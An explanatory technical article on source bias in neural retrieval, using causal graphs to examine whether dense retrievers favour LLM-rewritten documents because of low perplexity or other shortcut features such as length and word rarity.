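# Causal graphs for diagnosing shortcut features in neural ranking models

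## Neural ranking, source bias and how to read a causal graph

A neural ranker is a trained network that takes a query and a document and returns a relevance score. A search engine lists documents in order of this score. The score estimates true relevance, which human judges assess by reading the document and deciding whether it meets the need behind the query. Because a ranker learns from examples labelled by people, it can pick up any property that correlated with relevance in those examples. If the relevant documents also happened to be shorter or more smoothly written, then giving such documents higher scores lowers the network's training error. A shortcut feature is a property that a ranker uses because it correlated with relevance in training, although it does not make a document relevant.

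To tell whether a ranker has such a shortcut, a researcher needs to know whether a document's score would change if its wording changed and its content did not. A correlation between smooth prose and high scores isn't enough, because it may arise only because people who know a subject write smoothly about it. A causal graph, in which each arrow represents an effect of one variable on another, helps researchers work out which comparisons could answer this question.

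One such dispute is over why many neural rankers place documents written by large language models (LLMs) above human-written documents with the same content. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph to argue that retrievers overrate predictable text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) finds that predictability is a poor guide to what retrievers favour. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) traces the preference to the labels that retrievers learn from.

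### How a dense retriever learns to rank

For decades, search engines matched words. The classic formulas, TF-IDF and BM25, score a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words. They work poorly when the query and the document use different words for the same thing. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a passage that calls Sauron a villain.

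Neural networks were expected to bridge such gaps. But according to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), most of the ranking networks of the 2010s failed to beat well-tuned keyword search when trained on the limited data available to the public. In January 2019, Nogueira and Cho applied a network called BERT to a public ranking test, and the best score on the test rose from 0.281 to 0.359 in less than a week. A score of 1 would mean that a relevant passage always comes first.

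Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained that network in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses unlabelled text, with 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trains the network to predict them from the words on both sides. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a blank symbol. Because that symbol never appears in later use, the procedure replaces another 10% with random tokens and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Pre-training mainly produces a network that estimates how likely each word is in its context. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on labelled examples of one task.

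A dense retriever uses such a network as an encoder, which turns a text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues has two BERT encoders, one for questions and one for passages, and each puts out 768 numbers. The relevance score is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products:

score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₇₆₈d₇₆₈

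The passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so the system can compute embeddings in advance for the whole collection, here 21 million Wikipedia passages, and only look for the largest dot products at search time. On a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. This design matters for shortcuts because the same embedding serves every query, so anything it encodes about a document's wording enters every comparison. A re-ranker, the other common kind of neural ranker, processes the query and document together. This is more expressive but too slow for a whole collection, so a re-ranker usually reorders a short list that a faster method has fetched.

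Fine-tuning is where relevance comes in. Each training example holds a question, one relevant passage (the positive) and several others (the negatives), and training pushes down this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁⁻) + … + exp(sₙ⁻)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the positive, and s₁⁻ to sₙ⁻ are the scores of the negatives. If the positive scores 5 and two negatives score 3 and 2, the fraction is 148.4/175.9, or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the positive's score rises to 6, the loss drops to 0.07. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so a gap that comes from a passage's fluency lowers it as much as an equal gap that comes from its content.

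Negatives are plentiful because researchers treat any unlabeled passage as irrelevant by default. In the best version by Karpukhin and colleagues, the negatives for a question are the positives of the other questions in the same training batch, plus one passage that BM25 ranked high even though it lacks the answer.

Positives usually come from MS MARCO, a dataset that Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built from about a million questions put to Microsoft's search engine Bing and 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, Bing's retrieval system supplied around ten passages, and an editor wrote an answer from them and marked the passages used. Editors did not have to mark every useful passage, so some of the "negatives" in training are good answers that nobody marked. The half a million training queries have on average one marked passage each, according to *Evaluating Interpolation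 and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (2022). A mark therefore reflects both relevance and whatever led the editor to use that passage rather than the others.

ANCE and TAS-B, two models that recur in the experiments, go straight from predicting masked words to training on MS MARCO. Two others, Contriever and E5, have a stage in between, which Xion and Nejdl describe. This stage uses the same type of loss as above, but with pairs of texts gathered automatically from the web or Wikipedia instead of relevance labels. Researchers call the resulting model unsupervised. It can already rank documents, so they can measure a preference before and after training on relevance labels.

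### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given language model. The model assigns each word a probability given its context, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. For a text d of n words:

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(w₁ | context) + … + log p(wₙ | context)] )

If a model gives the words of a four-word text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and their geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely options. If a rarer synonym with probability 1/128 replaces the third word and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 1/4096 and the perplexity doubles to 8, although the text still means much the same. Perplexity, like length and word rarity, is a surface statistic, which means it can be computed from the wording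 alone, without knowing the query.

A text's perplexity depends on the model that predicts the words, and papers use different models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, used BERT, which predicts each word from all the others on both sides. They also left out the exponential, so the quantity they label PPL is the logarithm of perplexity, 1.39 instead of 4 in the example. Wang and colleagues followed them in using BERT. Huang and colleagues kept the exponential and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model that predicts each word only from the words before it. All of these measures fall when a text becomes more predictable, but a "unit of perplexity" in one paper is not the same size as in another, so effects per unit are not directly comparable.

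### The discovery of source bias

Source bias is a ranker's preference for machine-written documents over human-written ones with the same content. Machine-written pages on the web differ from human ones in topic and purpose, so a difference in rank between the two groups would be weak evidence of source bias. Dai and colleagues therefore paired human documents with machine rewrites of them. They used two collections of human text, SciFact (5,183 abstracts of scientific papers) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia documents), and had the language model Llama2 rewrite every document under the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They had ChatGPT do the same for SciFact only, because of the cost. Neither model saw the queries. They gave each rewrite the relevance label of its original and put the originals and rewrites into one corpus to be ranked together.

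The design depends on that inheritance, and the researchers checked it in three ways. First, a commercial embedding model gave most pairs a similarity above 0.95. This is the weakest check, since an embedding model is a neural network much like the ones being tested. Second, they drew 50 pairs from each collection and asked at least three annotators which text was more relevant to the query, without telling them which was machine-written. The majority answer was "equal" for every SciFact pair and for 98% of the NQ320K pairs. However, the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, and a sample of 50 would miss a small difference. Third, they ran each retriever on the human corpus alone and on the machine corpus alone. The four dense retrievers did about equally well on both, with gaps of at most 3.7 points in either direction at the top rank.

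They measured the preference with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard score for ranked lists that *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) defines formally. Each relevant document adds an amount that shrinks with its rank, such as 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The sum is then divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. NDCG@k counts only the first k places, and papers often multiply it by 100.

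Dai and colleagues graded the same mixed list twice, once with only the human documents counting as relevant and once with only the rewrites. They put the two grades together as

Relative Δ = (NDCG human − NDCG machine) / (½ × (NDCG human + NDCG machine)) × 100%

A negative Relative Δ means that the rewrites rank higher. For ANCE on SciFact, NDCG@1 was 15.3 for the human documents and 24.7 for the rewrites. The difference is −9.4 and half the sum is 20.0, so Relative Δ is −47.0%. Halving the sum doubles the result, so it matters when comparing papers. Xion and Nejdl print the formula without this step, which would give −23.5% here, but they report −47.0% for the same pair of scores. They also report −117.2% for another model, although no value could go beyond −100% without the halving.

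With Llama2 as the rewriter, Relative Δ at the top rank came out as follows.

| Ranker | Type | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | keyword | +25.6 | +70.5 |
| BM25 | keyword | +23.9 | +16.5 |
| ANCE | dense retriever | −47.0 | −26.9 |
| BERM | dense retriever | −37.0 | −51.8 |
| TAS-B | dense retriever | −45.3 | −7.1 |
| Contriever (fine-tuned) | dense retriever | −25.5 | −22.6 |

Every dense retriever favoured the machine-rewritten documents, while both keyword formulas favoured the human-written ones, which counts against the idea that the rewrites were simply better documents. Dai and colleagues suggest that the keyword formulas favoured human documents because these share more words with the queries, which humans also wrote. The keyword preference was less firm than it looks in the table, since BM25's Relative Δ was exactly zero on SciFact when ChatGPT did the rewriting.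 Re-rankers favoured the rewrites more strongly than retrievers did. When the re-ranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results for SciFact, Relative Δ fell to −67.3.

Relative Δ divides by the level of performance, so a small difference between low scores can produce a large value. TF-IDF's +70.5 comes from scores of 7.1 and 3.4, which are less than four points apart, whereas ANCE's −47.0 comes from a difference of more than nine points. Relative Δ also gets closer to zero when more of the top results are counted. ANCE's value on SciFact is −47.0 for the first result but −14.2 for the first five, because both members of a pair are often in the top five.

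Huang and colleagues use a newer measure, ΔNDSR@k, that leaves out relevance. It gives the first k places the same declining weights as NDCG, subtracts the total weight of the places held by machine documents from the total for human documents, and divides by the sum of all k weights. It runs from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human). If a human document ranks first and two machine rewrites follow, ΔNDSR@3 is (1 − 0.63 − 0.5)/2.13, or about −0.06. The two measures can give quite different impressions. For ANCE on a later benchmark's version of SciFact, Huang and colleagues report a ΔNDSR@5 of −0.025, too small to distinguish from zero.

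Comparing originals with their rewrites shows that machine rewriting changes these retrievers' scores. The rewrites use different vocabulary and are often shorter, with the average NQ320K document falling from 200 words to 174. Dai and colleagues also found that BERT gives the rewrites clearly lower perplexity, and they proposed this as part of the explanation. Because all of these properties changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed.

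### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another where the first directly affects the second. The absence of an arrow is an assumption too, namely that there is no direct effect. The variable whose effect is in question is the treatment, and the variable it may affect is the outcome. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, use smoking as the treatment, life expectancy as the outcome, and occupation as a third variable that influences both:

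smoking ← occupation → life expectancy, together with smoking → life expectancy

An invented example shows why the third node matters. In it, 80 of 100 miners smoke, and 20 of 100 clerks do. Miners live to 66 on average if they smoke and 70 if they don't. Clerks live to 76 if they smoke and 80 if they don't. Smoking shortens life by four years in either job, but smokers overall live to 68 on average and non-smokers to 78. The gap is ten years because most of the smokers are miners, who die younger than clerks whether or not they smoke.

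The ten-year gap comes from observing, which compares people according to what they already do. Intervening would give the four-year gap, since the average would be 71 if a decree made all 200 people smoke and 75 if it made nobody smoke. In the usual notation, P(Y | T = t) is the distribution of the outcome among cases that happen to have treatment t, and P(Y | do(T = t)) is the distribution if someone sets the treatment to t for everybody. An intervention deletes every arrow in the graph that points into the treatment, because under the decree a person's job no longer influences whether they smoke. Similarly, comparing the scores of existing low-perplexity and high-perplexity documents is observing, while editing a document to change its perplexity is intervening, provided the edit changes nothing else that matters.

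Occupation in this graph is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. It would make smoking and early death go together even if smoking were harmless. We can hold occupation fixed by comparing smokers with non-smokers within each occupation, then averaging the two gaps, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. This gives a gap of four years without any decree.

A mediator stands on the way from the treatment to the outcome:

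smoking → lung damage → life expectancy

Holding a mediator fixed is usually a mistake when the goal is to estimate the whole effect. Smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs may differ little in life expectancy, but only because the comparison has removed the main way smoking does harm. Holding the mediator fixed makes sense when the goal is to measure how much of the effect passes through it and how much does not.

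An instrument stands before the treatment:

cigarette tax → smoking → life expectancy

An instrumental variable has to shift the treatment, be unrelated to the confounders, and affect the outcome only through the treatment (the exclusion restriction). Suppose some regions, chosen by lottery, introduce a tax on smoking, the share of smokers there falls from 50% to 40%, and average life expectancy rises by 0.4 years. Dividing 0.4 by 0.1, the share of the population who quit, gives four years per person who quit, without requiring any data on occupation. If the same regions spend the revenue on hospitals, the exclusion restriction fails and the estimate wrongly includes the hospitals' effect on life expectancy. The figures for smoking and life expectancy look the same in either case, so detecting the problem requires knowing how the regions spent the money.

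The last two graphs have the same shape, and the role of each variable depends only on the question. If the question is what the tax does, smoking is a mediator. The research on source bias can also be read in both ways. Wang and colleagues ask how perplexity affects the relevance score, and they treat what a document says as the confounder and its source, human or machine, as the instrument. If the question is instead about the effect of machine rewriting itself, perplexity is a candidate mediator.

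A collider is a common effect of two variables:

musical talent → scholarship ← high grades

In an example that Keith and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a college gives scholarships to students with unusual musical talent and to students with high grades. Talent and grades are unrelated in the general population, but a scholarship holder who cannot play an instrument very probably has excellent grades, since otherwise they would have no scholarship. Looking only within one value of a collider, here the scholarship, creates an association that did not exist. A study that examines only the top ten results of a search engine runs the same risk. If a document can get into the top ten either by being on topic or by being smoothly written, the rougher documents there will tend to be more relevant, even if style and relevance are unrelated in the whole collection.

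Researchers who can only observe use the back-door rule to choose which variables to hold fixed. A back-door path is a route from treatment to outcome, following arrows in either direction, whose first arrow points into the treatment. The path through occupation is one. An unblocked back-door path carries association that is not the treatment's effect, so the rule requires a set of variables that blocks every such path and contains nothing the treatment influences. Holding a confounder fixed blocks the path through it, but holding a collider fixed opens a path that was already blocked. For smoking, the set should include occupation but not lung damage. If income also affects smoking and life expectancy but nobody has recorded it, the rule cannot be met, and researchers turn to an instrument.

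The rule takes the graph as given. Its arrows come from what researchers know or assume about the subject, and data alone seldom determine them. Time order helps, as Keith and colleagues point out, because a later event cannot affect an earlier one. A document is written before any retriever scores it, so no arrow can run from the score to the wording. Deciding whether to draw an arrow from perplexity to the score requires other evidence.

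## Shortcut features and the causal graph proposed for perplexity

Even if perplexity affects the relevance score, it may not be a shortcut. A good ranker has to respond to some details of wording, such as the word "not" in a medical warning. A change in the score is a fault if the wording changed but the true relevance did not.

### What counts as a shortcut

Machine learning has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts relative to a task. Whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant to it. A correlation between any other feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the survey's example, a model that sorts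 photographs into landbirds and waterbirds can do well by looking at the background, because waterbirds usually appear in front of water. This is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task were to classify them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

Correlations in the training data cannot show which features are relevant. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of food reviews to show that a feature can correlate with a label without affecting it, and can affect it without correlating with it. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The dish predicts the sentiment, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. Now suppose "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing"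 and "isn't disappointing" are equally common. Half of the reviews with "isn't" are positive, so the word doesn't predict the sentiment, although switching between "is" and "isn't" reverses the sentiment of any of these reviews. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of feature that researchers often call spurious. They use two probabilities from causal theory, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS):

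PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Y(X = x) is the label that a text would have if someone set the feature X to x and left the rest of the text unchanged. PN is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed. PS is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature. Both are averages over many texts.

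A director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS for positive sentiment, because swapping one name for another seldom changes the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues call such a feature irrelevant, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a high PN in "The differential will not grow", where it makes the sentence contradict an earlier statement that the differential compounds over time. Its PS is low, because adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence seldom produces a contradiction. A model has to use such a feature together with the words around it. When the researchers removed necessary features like this from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

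For a ranker, the label is true relevance to a query. A surface statistic A that correlated with relevance in training is then a shortcut feature if changing it, with the query and the content held fixed, leaves true relevance alone but moves the score:

E[ true relevance | do(A = a), content, query ] is the same for every a

E[ score | do(A = a), content, query ] differs between some values of a

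E stands for the average. When a feature is necessary, true relevance changes with A, so a score that also changes with A is not in itself an error. The ranker is wrong only if it scores a document higher for having the feature when the document lacks the other things that make it relevant.

### Term frequency, length and fluency

Term frequency is a necessary feature. If someone searches for the side effects of ibuprofen, replacing "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol" throughout a good page makes it useless, though replacing it with a brand name for the same drug does not. Adding "ibuprofen" ten times to a page about gardening does not make it relevant. *From Association to Causation* (2026) reports results for a re-ranker that discounts the words a document shares with the query and scores the rest. On three public benchmarks, this did worse than scoring plain similarity because the shared words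 carried much of the true relevance. The method helped in collections where many documents repeat the query's words without answering it.

Relying too much on a necessary feature can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Joshi and colleagues trained a BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The model was right on 99.2% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow and 12.9% of those where it did not. On high-overlap pairs from the ordinary benchmark, the figures were 96.4% and 82.5%. The first test also contained constructions that were rare in training, such as the passive voice, so its result cannot be attributed to word overlap alone. A test of a ranker has the same problem if the edited documents differ from ordinary ones in more than the feature of interest.

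Length is harder to classify. Padding a document should not change its true relevance, but most long documents are long because they cover more, and cutting them removes answers. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) study what they call a relevance prior, the chance that assessors will mark a document relevant whatever the query, and find that it correlates moderately with length in many datasets. BM25's built-in length correction is also a kind of prior, but one that its designers chose. Valentini and colleagues do not regard a learned prior as a problem in itself. It can help a retriever discard uninformative documents in a fixed collection, though in general search it may rank a short practical guide below an encyclopedic article that answers the query no better.

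Perplexity can be a shortcut only within a range where readers understand the text equally well. Over the range that machine rewriting covers, fluency does not seem to affect relevance. Annotators in the study by Dai and colleagues judged nearly every original and its rewrite equally relevant, and polishing an off-topic page does not bring it on topic. But a relevant passage scrambled until nobody can follow it no longer meets anyone's need, so some degree of fluency is necessary for relevance.

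### The graph, arrow by arrow

Wang and colleagues draw a causal graph of six variables. Two of these are document semantics, which is the meaning of the document's text, and query semantics, which is the information the query is meant to find.

source → perplexity ← document semantics

document semantics → true relevance ← query semantics

true relevance → score ← perplexity

The arrow from source to perplexity represents the lower perplexity of machine rewrites. The proposed causes are that language models tend to pick probable words when they generate text and that their imperfect training loses some of the rarer kinds of human writing. This is the best-supported arrow in the graph. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with a second language model, Qwen3-8B, and found it lower for machine text in all 12 collections. In the same study, machine-written passages also contained rarer words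 and were often shorter, but the graph has no node for either property. If rankers respond to word rarity or length, source can affect the score through a path that the graph omits, which matters a great deal when source serves as an instrument.

The graph includes an arrow from document semantics to perplexity because text on some subjects is harder to predict than text on others. Wang and colleagues give the example of casual conversation, which is more predictable than a research paper because it uses less specialised vocabulary. But a conversation and a paper also differ in style, even when they share a subject, as when two scientists discuss a result that they also publish. The example therefore mixes the effect of subject with the effect of wording, which the graph has to keep separate.

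Document and query semantics together determine true relevance almost by definition. In practice, however, researchers cannot observe true relevance directly, so they use labels, which have other causes as well. Valentini and colleagues found that the documents marked relevant in common datasets tend to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while annotators often leave niche or highly technical material unjudged. When a study substitutes labels for true relevance, wording may also influence the relevance node in the graph.

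Wang and colleagues justify the arrow from true relevance to the score by noting that retrievers learn to estimate relevance, so their scores approximate it. This explains why the two correlate, but a dense retriever's only inputs are the texts of the query and the document. If assessors changed their minds about a document's relevance, its score would stay the same. Arrows from document semantics and query semantics straight to the score would be more accurate.

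In the original graph, every back-door path from perplexity to the score passes through document semantics and then true relevance, so a researcher could block them all by comparing documents of equal true relevance. That comparison is not enough in the corrected graph, which has a direct arrow from document semantics to the score. Two equally relevant documents can differ in content, and a retriever may handle one subject better than another, so the researcher has to hold the content itself fixed.

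Wang and colleagues support the last arrow, from perplexity to the score, with an experiment and an argument from timing. In the experiment, they varied how randomly a language model chose its words, and average scores fell as average perplexity rose. The timing argument rules out the reverse arrow because the text is written before it is scored, but some other property of the wording could still affect both perplexity and the score. The retriever also never receives a perplexity value, which a separate language model computes from the same words, so at most the retriever responds to something in the text that correlates with perplexity.

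Xion and Nejdl therefore measured perplexity through the retrievers themselves. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder and used its predictions to calculate each passage's perplexity. For each query, they compared the relevant human passage with its machine rewrite and counted how often the one with lower perplexity also got the higher score. Chance would give 50%. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for the unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO, although the latter clearly tends to score machine text higher. The probabilities may be unreliable because the word-predicting layer was built for the original BERT, and later training had changed the encoder underneath it. Still, if low perplexity were the main reason for high scores, the rate should be well above 50%.

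Huang and colleagues examined about 57.6 million query-document pairs. For five retrievers trained on relevance labels, the within-query correlation between perplexity and score was between −0.033 and −0.021. Wang and colleagues predict a negative correlation, but squaring the strongest one gives about 0.001, so perplexity accounts for roughly a thousandth of the variation in scores. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of pairs because large differences in content across millions of documents could hide an effect, just as "isn't" has an effect without a correlation in Eisenstein's reviews.

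### Whether low perplexity is a legitimate signal

Wang and colleagues call the effect of true relevance on the score "unbiased" and the effect of perplexity "biased". The arrows in a causal graph only represent effects, so these labels come from a separate premise, which the researchers state, that the goal of retrieval is to match the semantics of documents with those of queries. Someone who wants a search engine to prefer readable pages could accept the whole graph and still want perplexity to affect the score.

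Researchers disagree about such cases because they use different standards. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% relied on a causal definition of "spurious". More often, the papers objected to a correlation because it would not hold in new data (44%), it was irrelevant to the task (36%), it caused harm (28%) or a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. These standards can lead to different conclusions about perplexity. Predictability is irrelevant if the task is only to match meaning, but people respond to it when reading. Whether the correlation holds in new data depends on what machines write. The harm falls mostly on human authors who lose readers.

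In an appendix, Wang and colleagues say they assume that perplexity should not affect relevance. They grant that the two may correlate, since a coherent document may be more relevant. Their argument relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People do not think about perplexity when they write, so predictable human prose could be a sign of coherence. But the researchers argue that language models generate text with perplexity as a goal, and that the gap between machine and human text has grown too large to reflect a difference in relevance. They suggest a threshold below which perplexity should not count. With a threshold of 10, for instance, the difference between perplexities of 4 and 8 would not matter, but a document with a perplexity of 30 might still be penalized.

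This argument fits pages that a model writes from scratch better than it fits faithful rewrites of existing pages. A page written from scratch can be fluent and wrong, so a ranker that relies on fluency may overrate it. A faithful rewrite of a relevant page is as relevant as the original, so its fluency does not give a false impression of its content. It is also doubtful that perplexity is a target in Goodhart's sense. Language models learn to predict human text, which lowers the perplexity of that text. The low perplexity of their own output is more a side effect of picking probable words.

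The researchers also accept that a preference for machine rewrites may not harm everyone. It can discourage human authors, but readers may get documents that are more coherent and pleasant to read. Some evidence about readers comes from *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024), an eye-tracking study that found the time people spend on a word rises linearly with its surprisal, including when they are looking for particular information. The surprisal of a word is −log p, where p is its probability in context, so the average surprisal of a text is the logarithm of its perplexity. If the linear relationship holds across a whole text, a rise in perplexity from 4 to 8 adds as much reading time per word as a rise from 8 to 16.

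The link between perplexity and reading time depends on the model used to measure perplexity. According to work cited in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), large models predict the next word better than small ones, but their surprisal values predict human reading times less well. A rewrite with very low perplexity under a large model may therefore save a reader less time than its perplexity suggests.

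More direct evidence that machine editing can help readers comes from a Google study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), which randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original or machine-simplified texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions and rated the reading 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. However, the model was asked to simplify each text with as little loss as possible, whereas the studies of source bias used the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". The result is a good reason to prefer the clearer of two equally relevant documents, but it does not justify ranking a fluent document above a less fluent one that answers the query better. That can happen whenever fluency adds to the score regardless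 of content.

### One variable in several roles

Wang and colleagues ask how perplexity affects the score, so perplexity is their treatment. They call document semantics, query semantics and true relevance confounders, but in their graph neither query semantics nor true relevance causes perplexity. A query does not affect how predictable an existing document is.

When estimating how machine rewriting affects the score, perplexity is both a mediator and a collider, because source and document semantics both have arrows into it. Comparing human and machine documents of equal perplexity is therefore risky. A human text as predictable as a typical machine text will usually have an easier subject, so the two groups would differ in content. Comparing each original with its rewrite avoids this problem if the rewrite preserves the content.

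A third question is how content affects the outcome, and here other authors draw the shortcut as a confounder. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, study networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. One task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. A nitrogen dioxide group is good evidence for this, but a network may rely on carbon rings because most of the mutagenic molecules in training had them. The path that worries the researchers is

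causal feature ← molecule → shortcut feature → representation → prediction

They call the shortcut feature the confounder, although strictly the molecule is the common cause and the shortcut feature lies on the back-door path from it. Holding the shortcut feature fixed still blocks that path. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that many machine learning papers use "confounder" as a synonym for "shortcut", and recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

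In *Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the shortcut is the length of a video. Viewers finish short videos more often whether or not they like them, so a recommender that learns from finished videos will favour short ones. The creator's intention influences both length and content. A wedding video, for example, is likely to be longer and to have touching music. The graph therefore contains the path

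content ← creator's intention → length → finished or not

The creator's intention is hidden, but length is not, so the researchers average over lengths:

P(finished | user, do(content)) = Σ P(finished | user, content, length) × P(length)

In an invented example, a site has equal numbers of cooking and concert videos, and 80% of the cooking videos but only 20% of the concert videos are short. One user finishes 70% of short and 30% of long cooking videos, and 80% of short and 40% of long concert videos. Overall, the user finishes 62% of the cooking videos and 48% of the concert videos, so a simple recommender would suggest cooking. The formula weights short and long videos equally, because half of all videos on the site are short, and gives 50% for cooking and 60% for concerts. This matches the user's preference for concert videos at either length.

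The same drawing is possible for documents. An author's expertise may shape both what a document says and how smoothly it reads:

document semantics ← author → perplexity → score

Wang and colleagues instead have document semantics acting directly on perplexity. The choice of graph changes how to estimate the effect of content on the score. If the author is a common cause of content and perplexity, perplexity lies on a back-door path that a valid estimate has to block. If content itself makes a text more or less predictable, perplexity is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect. Under either graph, estimating the effect of perplexity on the score requires changing a document's perplexity while keeping its content fixed.

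## Treatment: changing a surface statistic and nothing else

Nobody can change a document's perplexity directly. Measuring it with a different language model changes the perplexity but not the relevance score. Editing the document's words can change both the perplexity and the score, but it always changes other properties of the document too.

### Many rewrites, one perplexity

In the earlier four-word example, replacing one word with a much rarer synonym doubled the perplexity from 4 to 8. Slightly less usual phrasing throughout could do the same by making every word half as probable, and so could misspellings or a scrambled word order. A retriever might well score these texts differently, for instance if the rare synonym replaced a word that the query contains. P(score | do(perplexity = 8)) therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how the text is changed to reach 8.

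Low perplexity is just as ambiguous. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), a study of methods for steering what language models write, found that the perplexity of the resulting text did not correspond to its coherence. The suggested reason is that once a word has appeared 20 times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again, so a meaningless string of repeated words can have as low a perplexity as a clear paragraph.

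Causal questions about people raise the same difficulty. Someone can lose ten kilos through exercise, surgery or illness, and the effect on life expectancy depends on which. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) accept that such ambiguity is unavoidable in causal inference. They instruct a language model to change one attribute of a text, and the wording of the instruction determines which attribute changes. Asking for a "more helpful" reply is a different treatment from asking for a more helpful reply with additional relevant information.

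The same approach is possible for perplexity. A researcher can name an editing procedure g and estimate

effect of g = average of [ score(q, g(d)) − score(q, d) ]

This quantity is well defined, but it is the effect of the procedure used to lower perplexity. Two procedures that lower perplexity equally may affect scores differently. The same procedure can also change perplexity by different amounts in different collections. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with the language model Qwen3-8B and found that rewriting by Llama-2 lowered the average from 31.1 to 17.8 in a collection of financial texts, but only from 10.6 to 9.6 in one drawn from Wikipedia.

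### The temperature experiment

To vary perplexity without changing the meaning, Wang and colleagues used the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each candidate word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. Lower temperatures therefore produce more predictable text.

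Wang and colleagues had Llama-2 rewrite general web passages (DL19), biomedical papers (TREC-COVID) and scientific articles (SCIDOCS) at six temperatures from 0 to 1. For each temperature, they computed the average perplexity of the rewrites under BERT and the average score ANCE gave them for queries they were relevant to. As the temperature fell, average perplexity fell and the average score rose. The correlation between the two averages was below −0.8 in all three collections, and TAS-B and Contriever showed a similar pattern. They conclude that perplexity affects the score, since the rewriting left the meaning unchanged.

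Because the researchers set the temperature themselves, a difference in subject or author between the groups cannot explain the result. This makes the experiment good evidence that temperature affects scores. It is weaker evidence that perplexity is the reason, because temperature can also change the length of a rewrite, the rarity of its words and the chance that the model loses a detail, for example by picking an improbable word that is wrong.

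To check that relevance had not changed, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 examples for each combination of temperature and collection, 360 in all. Three annotators compared the relevance of each rewrite and its original to the query, without knowing which was which. A majority judged the two equally relevant in 356 cases and the rewrite more relevant in the other four.

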